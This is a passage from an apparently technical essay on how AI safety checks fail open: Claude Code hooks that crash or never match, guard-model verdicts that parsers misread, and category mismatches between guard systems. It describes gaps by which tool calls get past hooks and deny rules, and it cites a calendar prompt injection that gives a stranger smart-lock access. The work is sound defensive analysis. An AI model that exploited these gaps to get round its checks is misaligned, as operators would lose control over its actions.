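A hook's exit code and its JSON output can conflict. An exit code of 2 blocks the call whatever the JSON contains. With any other code, including 1, valid JSON alone determines the outcome, so a script that prints an approval and then crashes has approved the call. The documentation lists nine combinations in a table and advises authors to use only one of the two methods per hook. According to Anthropic's *Changelog*, Claude Code version 2.1.90, released on April 1, 2026, fixed a bug in which hooks that printed JSON and exited with code 2 did not block correctly.

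### Crashes, timeouts and unreadable replies

Since version 2.1.295, the author of a script or web hook can set the "onFailure" option to "block". The table compares what this setting and the usual default do before a tool call.

| What goes wrong | Default | With "onFailure" set to "block" |
|---|---|---|
| The script crashes without printing a decision | The call continues | Claude Code blocks the call |
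| The path to the script is wrong | The call usually continues | Claude Code blocks the call |
| The hook reaches its time limit | The call continues | Claude Code blocks the call |
| The script exits with 0 but prints invalid JSON | The call continues | Claude Code blocks the call |
| The web service returns an error or is unreachable | The call continues | Claude Code blocks the call |
| The hook reports success and returns nothing | The call continues | The call continues |
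| The script exits with 0 and prints other text before its JSON | The call continues | The call continues |

If a hook fails and the call continues, the call still has to pass the ordinary permission rules. How much protection remains depends on the user's settings. According to Anthropic, a hook's denial holds in every permission mode, including the one that skips approval prompts. A hook's failure matters most in that mode, because the hook may be the main restraint left.

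A failure can also change the result when several hooks check the same call. Claude Code applies the most restrictive decision it receives, but a failed hook doesn't return one. If the hook that would have denied the call crashes and another approves it, the approval stands and the user may not be prompted.

On most events, script and web hooks time out after ten minutes by default. A stalled check therefore delays the agent for ten minutes, and then the call continues. Anthropic tells users not to "count on a stalled hook to act as a gate".

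In the last two rows of the table, the blocking option makes no difference because Claude Code doesn't count either case as a failure. Treating silence as "no objection" is convenient because most calls are harmless and the script can simply end. But the harness can't distinguish a completed check from one that ended early with code 0. For example, a shell script normally exits with the code of its last command, so if a check fails and a log upload then succeeds, the script exits with code 0.

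The extra text in the last row may come from a greeting that the user's shell prints at startup. Claude Code then reads the whole output as plain text and ignores the denial inside it. The problem is recorded only in the debug log, not in the transcript. If a web service returned the same mixture, Claude Code would count it as a failure. Claude Code also ignores a decision at the wrong level of the JSON object, again without reporting an error.

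A denial can also be missed because it arrives too late. If a script hands its decision to a background process and exits, Claude Code may stop reading before that process sends a denial, and the call continues. Claude Code handles approvals more strictly. If a script prints an approval but leaves a background process attached to its output, Claude Code rejects the approval and blocks the call, which is sensible because the output may be incomplete.

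### Exceptions by event, operating system and interface

Claude Code can run hooks at more than 30 kinds of event, and the same exit code has different effects at different events.

| Event | Effect of exit code 2 | Effect of exit code 1 with no JSON, by default |
|---|---|---|
| Before a tool call | Blocks the call | The call continues |
| When a call needs permission | None | None |
| After a tool call | Too late to block; the model receives the error text | None |
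| When the agent finishes its work | Makes the agent keep working | The agent stops |
| When Claude Code creates a separate working copy of a project | Creation fails | Creation fails |
| Before a switch to another model | Blocks the switch | The switch continues |

A timeout in a hook that runs before a model switch blocks the switch, but a timeout in a hook that runs before a tool call doesn't block the call. A developer who learned what a timeout does in one kind of hook could easily get it wrong in another.

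A hook on the permission event must deny a request through its JSON. If it exits with 2, which means "block" elsewhere, the request proceeds as usual. Setting "onFailure" to "block" makes a crash deny the request, but exiting with 2 still has no effect.

Wrong paths cause a related confusion, because Python exits with 2 when it can't find a script and Node.js exits with 1. Under the contract, a mistyped path to a Python hook should therefore block every matching tool call, while the same mistake with a Node.js hook lets them all continue. Claude Code makes an exception when the agent is about to finish. It lets the agent stop if a hook exits with 2, writes nothing to standard output and reports a missing file, presumably because a typo would otherwise force the agent to keep working.

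On Windows, the default can reverse. Claude Code normally runs script hooks there through Git Bash, a Unix-style shell included with the version-control package Git for Windows. If it can't find Git Bash, it uses Microsoft's PowerShell and accepts only exit codes 0 and 2 as valid results from hooks that run through a shell before a tool call. Any other code, or a timeout, blocks the call unless the hook's author has chosen otherwise. If someone later installs Git for Windows, the same hook starts failing open, a change that person has little reason to expect. Anthropic documents this and advises hook authors to set the failure behavior explicitly.

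The effect of a timeout also depends on whether the hook is a function or a script. Developers who use Anthropic's Agent SDK, a software library for building agents, can write a hook as a function inside their own program. If that function times out before a tool call, Claude Code blocks the call. Anthropic justifies a similar rule for hooks that check a user's prompt by saying that the function may be a policy gate that "must not fail open". The same reasoning applies to a script that enforces a policy, but a script that times out lets the call continue by default.

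Before November 3, 2026, the action still ran if these functions failed in other ways. On that date, Anthropic extended the blocking option to those failures. The documentation lists no such option for hooks that call a tool on an MCP server. If the tool returns an error or the server isn't connected, the action continues. So if a team moved a check from an SDK function to an MCP tool without changing the check itself, a timeout would no longer block the action.

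### Patterns that match no tool

These rules apply only if the hook starts. Each hook can have a matcher, a pattern that selects the tools it covers. If the matcher contains only letters, digits and a few separators, Claude Code compares it with the tool's whole name, and the comparison is case-sensitive. If it contains any other character, Claude Code treats it as a regular expression, a search pattern that can match anywhere in the name.

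An engineer who wants a hook to cover every tool from one MCP server might enter only the prefix that the tools' names share. Because that prefix contains only plain characters, Claude Code looks for a tool with exactly that name, finds none and never runs the hook. Anthropic describes this mistake and the correct form. It also notes that when a server is bundled with a plugin, the plugin's name is added to the names of the server's tools, so a pattern written for the server's own name never matches them.

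Neither mistake produces an error. The pattern is valid, and the menu of configured hooks still lists the hook. The blocking option doesn't help either, because it responds only when a hook fails, and this hook never starts. The engineers can find the problem by making the agent attempt a harmless action that the hook should block.

A correct pattern can also fail to match on another machine. On Windows without Git Bash, Claude Code gives the model a PowerShell tool instead of its usual Bash tool. A hook that covers only Bash never runs there, so the stricter rule for failed hooks on such machines doesn't apply to it.

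New tools can have the same effect. In April 2026, Claude Code gained a tool called Monitor, which can start shell commands in the background and follow their output. Hooks written for Bash did not cover those commands until version 2.1.314. Claude Code now presents such a command to the hook as a Bash call, much as Kubernetes converts an object to the form that a webhook expects. This is better than expecting everyone who writes hooks to keep track of new tools, but it covers only the pairs of tools that Anthropic has linked.

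### Whether a broken hook should stop work

When a hook fails, the default resembles what XACML calls a permit-biased enforcement point, though other checks still follow. This makes sense because users write hooks for many purposes besides safety. Anthropic's examples include formatting files after an edit, sending desktop notifications, logging commands and reminding the model of project conventions. If a logging script fails because the disk is full, few developers would want their agent to stop too.

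A project can also share its hooks through its code repository. If failed hooks always blocked, one faulty script could halt the agents of everyone working on the project. If the broken hook covered the editing tools, the agent might not be able to repair the script. KEDA's developers had a similar reason to let changes through when their webhook is unavailable.

Letting a call run when the hook crashes is the wrong default for a hook that enforces a safety rule. Such a hook exists because some calls should never run, and a crash provides no evidence that the current call is harmless. The error notice helps only if someone reads it before the command finishes, which may not happen in an unattended session.

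A simple comparison of costs makes the difference clearer. Consider only the calls for which the hook fails. Let *p* be the share of them that it should have blocked, *H* the damage from letting one of those through, and *C* the cost of blocking a harmless call. Blocking on failure is cheaper when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

For a formatter, *p* is zero, so blocking is never worthwhile. For the shop's database hook, suppose that a needless interruption costs 5 dollars of an engineer's time and that one call in 10,000 is dangerous. Blocking is then worthwhile if a dangerous call would cost more than about 50,000 dollars, as losing the order database might.

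That calculation assumes failures are unrelated to danger. An attacker who can influence the agent's commands may find one that makes the check crash or stall, so failures would tend to coincide with attacks. If one failure in ten involved a dangerous call, blocking would be worthwhile whenever such a call caused more than 45 dollars in damage. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why a low failure rate in ordinary use is a weak reason to fail open. Any permission rules behind the hook would reduce the expected damage and raise both thresholds.

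The "onFailure" option lets a hook's author make this choice, since the author usually knows what the hook is for. When it is set to "block", a script that prints an approval but exits with code 1 counts as having failed. The option has no effect on hooks that run in the background or on several hooks that run when an agent finishes its work. Blocking when the agent finishes would send the model back to work, and Anthropic points out that the model can't repair a hook that won't run.

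Outside the Windows exception, the call still continues by default when a script or web service fails to answer. Changing that would disrupt existing hooks, including those that exit with 1 only to warn. Kubernetes limited this problem by introducing its stricter default in a new version of the registration format. Claude Code could apply a stricter default only to hooks that run before a tool call. That would probably suit most authors, because formatters run after an edit, when nothing is left to block, but anyone whose logger runs before the call would have to opt out.

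Anthropic has also made failing closed optional in other parts of Claude Code. Version 2.1.83, from March 2026, added a setting that makes the program exit if its sandbox can't start, instead of running without one. Version 2.1.92 added a setting that lets organizations block startup until Claude Code has fetched their current central settings. In November 2026, Anthropic adopted a stricter default for one of its own checks. In auto mode, which relies on its guard model, some configurations used to fall back on a built-in classifier if the server couldn't check a call. Claude Code now asks the user about such calls or denies them, unless the user restores the old behavior.

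### Hard rules and the permission system

Anthropic advises users to enforce "a hard allow or deny" through the permission system instead of a hook. The immediate reason is that the optional filter, which decides from a command's text whether to start a hook, is only best-effort. When Claude Code can't determine which commands the text contains, it errs on the safe side and runs the hook.

The advice is also sound because the harness applies permission rules itself, so enforcing them doesn't depend on a separate script that might be missing, slow or broken. A hook's approval can't override a rule that denies a call. However, on some machines without centrally managed settings, a mod, which is a plugin that runs inside Claude Code's own process, can approve a call that a hook blocked.

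However, permission rules can't replace every hook. The shop's script could look up which database a command would reach, which a rule that only matches command text can't do. The engineers could deny the most obvious commands by rule, keep the script with "onFailure" set to "block", and give the agent a database account that can only read. With that account, the agent could not erase the orders even if either check had a mistake.

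The permission system has also weakened denials in ways the user would not expect. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* describes a flaw in which a limit on analysis turned a configured denial into a request for approval, and VPNCentral's *Critical Claude Code flaw could bypass deny rules with long command chains* traces the fix to the April 1, 2026 release. Later that month, Anthropic fixed two other bugs with the same effect. One bug made certain compound commands trigger a prompt even though a rule denied them. The other let a hook that returned "ask" override a rule that denied the call.

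Asking a person is a reasonable fallback when no rule covers a call, since they may know something the program doesn't. It is a poor substitute for a denial that someone has already configured, because people often approve dangerous commands, as Anthropic's paid testers did. It is even worse if the prompt doesn't mention the denial. In sessions that can't show a prompt, Claude Code denies a call that needs permission unless a hook or other program decides it, so falling back to asking can be safer when nobody is there to approve the call.

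## Guard model verdicts that the calling program misreads

A guard model is a language model, so it produces its verdict as text, which the calling program has to convert into a decision to allow or block the input. Some programs instead compare the probabilities that the model assigned to the words "safe" and "unsafe". With either method, the program can misread a correct verdict and record the opposite.

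Most published examples of misread verdicts come from tests of guard models and of judges, which are models that grade other models' output. Deployed guards need the same kind of code to read their verdicts.

### Finding the verdict in a reply

The simplest way for a program to read a guard model's verdict is to search the reply for a label. Because "unsafe" contains "safe", a program that searches for "safe" first will read every "unsafe" verdict as "safe". The verdict parser in *Context Over Content* (2026), a study of automated judges, searches for "unsafe" first for this reason.

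*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes what was evidently the same bug with "correct" and "incorrect". In the first run, the program counted 190 answers as correct, 10 as retracted and none as incorrect, which would mean that a very small model made no mistakes on a trivia test. The researchers noticed the bug because these counts were impossible, and fixed it by matching whole words and looking for "incorrect" first. They advise checking for impossible values before trusting any label. The bug is harder to notice in a live guard, because most inputs are harmless and a day without blocks can look normal.

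Many programs try several methods of reading a verdict in turn. *Context Over Content* uses four: a keyword on the verdict line, phrases such as "not safe", a numeric score, and finally a second model that classifies the reply. This produced a verdict for all 18,240 judgments, but some may be wrong. As described, the keyword search would match "safe" in a verdict line that reads "not safe", and the program would never reach the step that handles the phrase.

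*BioFirewall* (2026), a screening layer for AI agents that design genomes, looks for a JSON verdict and then searches the text for "refuse", "flag" and "allow", in that order. A reply such as "no reason to flag this design" would therefore count as a flag. If no word matches, the program records an empty verdict. One experiment treats an empty verdict as "no hazard", while another drops the case from the count.

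### A parsing failure recorded as SAFE

*Recursive Language Models for Jailbreak Detection* (Shavit, 2026) describes a detector for jailbreaks, which are texts that try to make a model ignore its rules. The detector labels each input as malicious or safe before it reaches an agent. It splits long inputs into segments so that a short attack can't hide in a long document. A worker model screens each segment and returns a verdict, a confidence from 0 to 100, any attack types it found and an explanation.

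The program tries to read each reply as JSON, then as a Python dictionary. If both fail, it fills in a default verdict of SAFE with a confidence of 0, no attack types and the explanation "Segment classified as SAFE." Another step replaces any phrases in the explanations that mention a parsing failure. Anyone reading the explanation would conclude that the worker had cleared the segment.

The program then combines the segments. If *m* is the number of segments recorded as malicious, the verdict on the whole input is

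MALICIOUS if *m* > 0, otherwise SAFE

Shavit calls this rule conservative, which is true only for readable verdicts, where one malicious segment is enough to stop the document. An unreadable verdict adds nothing to *m*. Suppose the seventh of a document's 20 segments contains an attack. The worker detects it, but its reply breaks off before the JSON is complete. The program records that segment as SAFE, *m* stays at zero and the document goes through. It would also go through if all 20 replies were unreadable.

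The program gives a confidence of 0 to every input it labels SAFE at this stage, so a 0 doesn't indicate a misread verdict. Fixed rules then check the full text and can still change the verdict to MALICIOUS, but only if they find particular signs, such as indirect instructions about weapons.

Shavit's theorem states that if any segment is correctly identified as malicious, the combined verdict is MALICIOUS before the fixed rules apply. This doesn't help with the seventh segment, because the program lost the worker's verdict before combining the segment verdicts. The final verdict can in principle be ERROR, but a segment's verdict can only be MALICIOUS or SAFE, so the program can't report a parsing failure in the final verdict.

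In tests with three different screening models, the detector caught between 92.5% and 98% of 400 attacks. Shavit does not report how many replies were unreadable, so any of the 8 to 30 missed attacks could have been parsing failures.

If the program treated every segment with an unreadable reply as malicious, and 1% of replies were unreadable at random, it would block a harmless 20-segment document with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Retrying each of those segments once would reduce this to about 0.2%, provided the failures really were random. A better rule would add a third segment verdict for unreadable replies. The program would return MALICIOUS if any segment was malicious, ERROR if none was malicious but at least one was unreadable, and SAFE only if the worker had judged every segment safe.

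### Reading probabilities at the wrong position

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. A program can therefore block the input whenever a guard model gives "unsafe" a higher probability than "safe" at the position where the verdict belongs. This is fast and avoids parsing the reply, but the program must compare the probabilities of the right tokens at the right position.

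*Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used this method on two openly available guard models, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. Llama Guard 3 writes two line breaks before its verdict. When the researchers read the label probabilities at the first output position, they measured a block rate of zero for a guard that blocks almost everything. A line break was the likely output there, so both labels had almost no probability, but comparing them still produced a verdict. The invented figures below illustrate the effect for one harmful input.

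| | Verdict position | First position |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "unsafe" | 0.96 | 0.00001 |
| Probability of "safe" | 0.03 | 0.00003 |
| Sum of the two | 0.99 | 0.00004 |
| Result of the comparison | Unsafe | Safe |

Zhang and colleagues now report the average of this sum, which they call the probability mass on the two labels, for every run. If it is far from 1, they treat the run as a format failure instead of a result. The check takes almost no extra computation, because the program already has both probabilities. If a program divides the probability of "unsafe" by the sum to get a risk score, the score doesn't show whether the sum was far from 1. In the right-hand column, the score would be 25%, which looks like an ordinary low-risk result.

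The check also catches a subtler mistake with spaces. A model's vocabulary usually has separate tokens for a word with and without a space before it, and a program that reads the wrong one for that position will find little probability on it.

However, the sum would still be close to 1 if a program swapped the two labels, so developers also need to test with inputs whose correct verdict they know. An average can also hide a minority of failures. If the sum were near 0 for 5% of inputs and near 1 for the rest, the average would be about 0.95, so a deployed program should check the sum for each input.

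The same study also estimates, from the guard's internal activity, whether the guard recognized the harmful content, and it handles missing results more carefully than Shavit's detector. When the estimate is unreliable, the software returns no value instead of "no", so later steps can't mistake a missing measurement for a negative one.

### Refusals, provider blocks and cut-off replies

Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, compared 33 systems that screen text for harmful content, including general-purpose models prompted to act as guards. Such a model sometimes refuses to reply because the text it is supposed to classify is harmful. Waibl and colleagues sort the responses as follows:

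| Response | Treatment |
|---|---|
| The reply begins with a label | Counts as that verdict |
| The model's provider blocks the request or the reply | Counts as "harmful" |
| The model writes a refusal instead of a label | No verdict, excluded |
| The reply is cut off or unparseable, or the provider returns an error | No verdict, excluded |

Waibl and colleagues mark every rate that excludes responses and report how many were excluded for each reason. In one content moderation test, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave no verdict on 19.7% of the inputs, mostly because it wrote refusals instead. Waibl and colleagues call a guard that declines a fifth of its traffic "unusable", however accurate it is on the rest.

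Provider blocks are harder to classify. When Anthropic's safety classifiers block a response, the program receives an empty reply and a separate field that gives "refusal" as the reason. A program that reads only the text would find no verdict. Waibl and colleagues count these blocks as "harmful" because Anthropic documents them as the output of its safety classifiers. Their saved results for the jailbreak tests lacked the reason field, so they used the empty replies to identify blocks in those tests.

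Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 14.4% of benign prompts in the jailbreak tests if the stops count as blocks, but 3.5% if they are excluded. Which figure applies depends on how the operator's program handles an empty reply. If the program lets the input through, the false alarms caused by stops disappear, but so do more than 3,700 correct blocks across the jailbreak and prompt-injection tests.

The published counts also show why one default for all unreadable replies is a poor choice. In those tests, gpt-oss-20b wrote refusals on about 27% of harmful prompts and 2% of benign ones, so a refusal was fairly good evidence of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies, however, were cut off on about 5% of harmful prompts and 27% of benign ones. A calling program could sensibly treat gpt-oss-20b's refusals as blocks, but treating Claude's cut-off replies the same way would block over a quarter of the benign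 prompts.

Even when a guard model's reply is readable, the recorded verdict depends on the code that interprets it. The measured detection rate of one guard model, ThinkGuard, was about 9 points higher than in a run six months earlier, which Waibl and colleagues attribute to changes in the code that maps replies to verdicts. By comparison, the five best systems for screening user inputs were within 2 points of one another. Four other guard models return separate labels for the user's request and the AI's response, so a program can mistakenly use the request's label when it needs the response's, or the reverse.

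### What unreadable verdicts do to the miss rate

Suppose a guard model receives 1,000 harmful inputs and 5% of its replies are unreadable, leaving 950 readable verdicts. If the guard detects 90% of the inputs with readable verdicts, it catches 855 and misses 95. The overall miss rate depends on how the calling program treats the 50 unreadable replies.

| An unreadable verdict means | Missed | Out of | Share missed |
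|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 95 + 50 = 145 | 1,000 | 14.5% |
| Unsafe | 95 | 1,000 | 9.5% |
| Excluded from the count | 95 | 950 | 10.0% |

If *u* is the share of verdicts on harmful inputs that the calling program can't read, and *d* is the detection rate on the readable ones, the measured miss rate is 1 − *d*(1 − *u*) when the program counts unreadable verdicts as safe, (1 − *d*)(1 − *u*) when it counts them as unsafe, and 1 − *d* when it excludes them.

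A published miss rate can exclude inputs for which the guard's verdict was unreadable, but a live program has to handle every input. If 5% of the verdicts on harmful inputs are unreadable and the program treats them as safe, a published miss rate of 10% would become 14.5% with the same guard.

The miss rate depends more on how the calling program treats unreadable replies as those replies become more common. On Waibl and colleagues' own set of jailbreak prompts, gpt-oss-20b gave readable verdicts on 4,213 of 5,507 harmful prompts and detected 70% of those 4,213. Its miss rate is 30% if unreadable replies are excluded, about 46% if the program treats them as safe, and about 23% if it treats them as unsafe.

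Treating unreadable verdicts as unsafe gives the lowest miss rate. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which checks developers' prompts to coding agents for confidential data, takes this approach and blocks a prompt if the classifier times out, returns an error, or gives an unreadable reply or an unknown decision. But this also blocks harmless inputs, which are usually far more common than harmful ones. If 5% of replies to 100,000 harmless inputs were unreadable, the program would block 5,000 of them for that reason alone.

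Excluding unreadable verdicts from a published rate is reasonable if they are rare and unrelated to what the researchers are measuring. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) excludes unreadable scores but reports that they made up less than 3% of each judge's scores and were about equally common in the conditions it compares. *JudgeSense* (2026) reports that one judge declined a quarter of the items in a test, while another declined none of them when given identical prompts. The declined items weren't a random sample, so a rate based on the rest could be badly wrong.

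Reporting a range avoids guessing. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) measures how often a judge's verdict flips after a change that should not affect it. For one judge, 153 of 735 comparisons had malformed JSON. The study gives one figure that excludes these and another that counts each as a flip. Counting every malformed reply as unchanged would give a lower figure than the first, so the first isn't quite the best case, just as 10% isn't the lowest value in the table above.

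### Judges that rarely return a readable verdict

Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, tested seven open models as judges of how safely chatbots respond to people in distress. The judges had to write out their reasoning and then give their scores in JSON. All seven received the same instructions and the same number of retries. Three of them often failed to produce the format:

| Model | Items with a readable verdict |
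|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% |
| Mistral Nemo | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56% |

At 22% coverage, a judge's detection rate is very uncertain. If the judge caught 90% of the failures among its readable verdicts, its true rate could be anywhere from 20% to 98%, assuming coverage is the same for failures as for other items.

Three other models wrote clean JSON but gave nearly every response a high score and caught at most 2% of the safety failures. A developer who chose a judge by how reliably its output parsed would have preferred these three. Of the seven models, only Gemma 4 26B both followed the format and distinguished good responses from bad ones.

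Keeman and Keeman then trained that model further. The first trained version usually ended its JSON after six numeric scores and left out the last field, which flagged whether the user was in crisis. Its output still parsed 96.9% of the time, but its agreement with the target on the crisis flag fell from 0.65 to 0.03, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the next version they moved the flag away from the end, and agreement rose to 0.84. A program that checks only whether the JSON is valid would not detect the missing flag. If it also reads a missing flag as "no crisis", it would report no crisis even for users who needed help.

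The other difficulty came from compressing the model to save memory. A strongly compressed version cut off about 16% of its outputs partway through the JSON, while a less compressed one gave clean output 99.7% of the time. Engineers who compress a guard model therefore need to retest whether the calling program can read its verdicts.

### Constrained output

The strict mode that stopped the invented fields in Ronacher's trials can also make verdicts readable, because it blocks every token that would break the required format. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), one judge's free-text verdicts were readable only about 76% of the time, partly because the researchers had allowed it unusually little reasoning. With the format enforced, every judge gave valid verdicts at least 99.8% of the time on every test.

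Constrained output does much less for correctness than for formatting. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that for two models that already wrote valid tool calls, enforcing the format changed accuracy by 0.0 percentage points. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), all 21 models passed the JSON checks more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. Enforcing the format on three of those models changed the share of correct values by −0.7 to 3.3 percentage points. One model passed the JSON checks less often with enforcement than without it, so a program should still validate what it receives.

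*The Constraint Tax* (2026) found that enforcing the output format in small models turned some errors into wrong answers with valid formatting. A program can detect invalid JSON and retry, but a wrong answer in valid JSON passes that check. These three studies did not test safety verdicts, but the judges that wrote clean JSON and missed nearly every safety failure suggest that safety verdicts can also be wrong despite valid formatting.

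The choice of permitted labels also matters for a guard model. If the format allows only "safe" and "unsafe", a model that would otherwise have refused or run out of space has to pick one, and the program receives an ordinary verdict with no sign that something went wrong. In the right-hand column of the probability table, for example, the two labels together had a probability of 0.00004, but constrained output would still choose between them and would most likely return "safe". Developers can keep some evidence of such failures by adding a third label for inputs that the guard can't judge, and by checking the probabilities from before the constraint if the software provides them.

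## Content and tool categories that components define differently

The shop's 800-dollar goodwill credit got past the policy server because the server did not classify it as a refund. Guard models and tools can fail in the same way when two components define a label such as "hate" or "destructive" differently.

### Matching 13 guards to one set of categories

Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Localization*, ran into this problem when they compared 13 guards on texts in Singapore's languages. Their benchmark, RabakBench, has six categories: hate, insults, sexual content, physical violence, self-harm and other misconduct. All except insults and physical violence have two levels of severity. Eleven of the guards have category lists of their own, and the researchers matched each entry to RabakBench's categories by comparing the definitions. Some of the results:

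| Guard | Its category | Matching RabakBench category |
|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety | Hate | Hate or insults |
| OpenAI Moderation | Hate/threatening | Severe hate and physical violence |
| Qwen3Guard | Unethical acts | Milder hate, insults and milder misconduct |
| Perspective API | Toxicity, severe toxicity, insult, profanity | Insults |
| Llama Guard 3 | Defamation | Insults |
| Llama Guard 3 | Privacy | None |

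Suppose the shop's chat filter ends a conversation over hate speech but allows insults, because customers with broken kettles are often rude. Amazon's guard has separate categories for hate speech and insults. If the shop switched to Azure's guard, whose "Hate" category can cover both, the filter might start ending conversations with rude customers even though nobody had changed its rules.

Even categories with identical names can cover different content. RabakBench bases its hate category on traits that Singapore's constitution and employment guidelines protect. Those traits don't include sexuality, so the labeling instructions classify abuse about a person's sexuality as an insult. A developer outside Singapore would probably expect to find it under hate.

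Components also define severity levels differently. RabakBench has two levels of sexual content, and the milder one includes factual talk about condoms. Chua and colleagues matched the sexual categories of Azure's and Amazon's guards to both levels, but those of Google's Model Armor and Llama Guard only to the explicit one. Qwen3Guard has an extra verdict, "controversial", which the researchers counted as unsafe. An operator who counted it as safe would have a more permissive guard.

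Some categories have no equivalent in another system. In the mapping, Perspective API has no category for sexual content, self-harm or misconduct, and Model Armor has none for self-harm. Llama Guard's categories for privacy, elections, intellectual property and specialized advice have no counterpart in RabakBench, so the researchers left them out.

Because of these mismatches, Chua and colleagues mainly report whether each guard flagged a text under any of the matched categories. They acknowledge that the mapping is imprecise and consider these yes-or-no scores more robust. That seems right for an operator who blocks everything a guard flags, but the scores conceal errors that matter to an operator who treats categories differently. For example, a guard that labeled a suicidal message as sexual content would still count as correct.

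The choice of categories also affects the ranking, which uses F1 scores. These combine the share of harmful texts that a guard flags with the share of its flags that are correct. Perspective API averaged 28.4 out of 100, the second-lowest of the 13. It has no category for misconduct, the most common label in the benchmark, so its low score partly reflects what the product is for. Language also affects Perspective's score, which was only 1.0 on Tamil.

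A guard can also receive no credit for a reasonable label. One of RabakBench's examples of misconduct is a question about how to record someone secretly. If Llama Guard classed it as a privacy violation, the flag would presumably not count, because the mapping leaves out the privacy category.

### Relabeling nine datasets

Researchers who combine existing safety datasets have the same difficulty with the labels. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) merged samples from nine datasets into the GuardZoo benchmark. Some datasets used different names for similar violations, and others recorded only whether a text was safe. The researchers aligned the categories and removed overlaps, which left 19. They then combined categories that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination, to reach 15.

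The researchers relabeled all 32,460 samples because they found that translating the old labels into the new categories introduced mismatches and noise. Three models from different companies judged each sample, and the researchers accepted a label only if all three agreed on whether the sample was safe and on exactly which categories it violated. The models agreed on 20,133 samples (62%), and human annotators decided the other 12,327.

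The 38% includes cases where two models both labeled a sample unsafe but one listed an extra category, so it is not a rate of disagreement about safety. Over a third of the unsafe samples belong to more than one category. Mo and colleagues don't report how often the human annotators agreed with one another, so the final labels may be less certain than the term "gold standard" suggests.

Llama Guard 3's results on GuardZoo show how much harder it is to match categories than to detect harm. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

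| Test | Detecting unsafe samples | Naming the categories (average over all 15) |
|---|---|---|
| The guard as released | 69.9 | 3.9 |
| After training on GuardZoo's labels | 90.5 | 68.8 |
| The trained guard on two datasets left out of training | 66.1 | 28.9 |

Mo and colleagues attribute the low category scores of untrained guards to how hard it is to adapt them to an unfamiliar set of categories. Training raised the scores a great deal, but the gain was much smaller on the two datasets the guard had not trained on, even though annotators had labeled them with the same 15 categories. An operator who trains a guard on new categories should therefore test it on text from the intended application.

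Categories written for chatbots also fit agents poorly. Mo and colleagues point out that an agent that deletes a user's emails without permission breaks an agent-safety rule but may violate no rule about harmful content or cyberattacks. In one GuardZoo sample, a user asks about a doctor's appointment, and text planted in the calendar entry leads the agent to give a stranger permanent access to a smart lock. The annotators labeled this as agent safety, cyberattack and non-violent unethical behavior. A guard with only the usual content categories might not flag a polite request to add a guest.

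The same name can cover different conduct in different settings. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the example of a privacy violation, which means different things on social media and in a personnel department. They built a benchmark from more than 150 published policies and tested 19 guards on it. From version 2 to version 4, Llama Guard's F1 score rose from 49.7 to 62.1 on social media messages but fell from 64.4 to 6.0 on cases based on the EU's data protection law. An operator who upgraded to get better social media moderation could lose most of the guard's data protection coverage, even though the labels "safe" and "unsafe" stayed the same.

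### A common list or a written policy

The nearest thing to a standard list of categories for guards is the hazard taxonomy of MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. Meta based Llama Guard 3's categories on it. In the mapping by Chua and colleagues, Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard 4 and another open model, PolyGuard, all have the same 13 numbered categories, from violent crimes to elections, so a program written for one of them can interpret the category numbers of the other two without a mapping.

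But guards can apply the same list differently. Llama Guard 3 scored 46.8 on the Tamil texts, and Llama Guard 4 scored 73.8. The list also has no category for an agent that exceeds its permissions, or for ordinary insults, which the researchers had to match to defamation.

Small departures from the list can also cause errors. A fourth model, DuoGuard, has nearly the same categories but omits defamation and elections and adds one for jailbreaks. In Chua and colleagues' list, the fifth category is defamation for Llama Guard and specialized advice for DuoGuard. A program that identified categories by their position in Llama Guard's list would therefore mislabel DuoGuard's results.

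The alternative is to give the guard the operator's own policy along with each text. *SingGuard* (2026) describes such a guard from the Chinese company Ant Group. It receives a list of rules in ordinary language, checks the content against them and returns a verdict, usually with the title of the rule that the content breaks. The operator can change a rule without retraining the model, and there is no mapping to maintain because the labels are the operator's own.

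This makes the operator responsible for writing rules that cover every risk, because the guard may label a risk safe if no rule mentions it. If the shop's policy restricts refunds and doesn't mention credits, a guard that follows it exactly will let the goodwill credit through, just as the policy server did.

A guard may also fail to follow the policy it receives. Ant Group's researchers warn that putting new rules in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will apply them, because a model trained on fixed labels tends to fall back on those. They therefore trained SingGuard on the same content under different policies, for example by narrowing a rule or adding an exemption and then relabeling the content to match. In tests with changed rules, SingGuard's average accuracy was 74%, compared with 65% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model.

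A program that calls a guard model with several output modes has to account for which mode the guard is using. In SingGuard's hybrid mode, if the model is confident enough, it stops after a single word, "safe" or "unsafe". It names the broken rule only when it continues. A program that handles each rule differently would get no rule for the violations the model is most confident about.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard also takes a written policy. Chua and colleagues gave it RabakBench's own categories as its policy, while guards with fixed categories relied on the mapping. gpt-oss-safeguard averaged 81.7, slightly below the 82.3 of Qwen3Guard, which has fixed categories. The advantage of matching definitions evidently did not outweigh other differences between the models.

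### Four hints about what a tool does

Since March 2025, Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers have been able to categorize each tool they offer with four true-or-false labels, called hints. In March 2026, the protocol's maintainers published an account of how the hints were working in practice. The table lists each hint, the value a client should assume if a server leaves it out, and a cautious response to that value.

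| Hint | What it means if true | Default | Cautious response to the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | False | Assume that it can make changes |
| Destructive | Its changes may do more than add things | True | Ask the user before calling it |
| Idempotent | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | False | Don't retry automatically |
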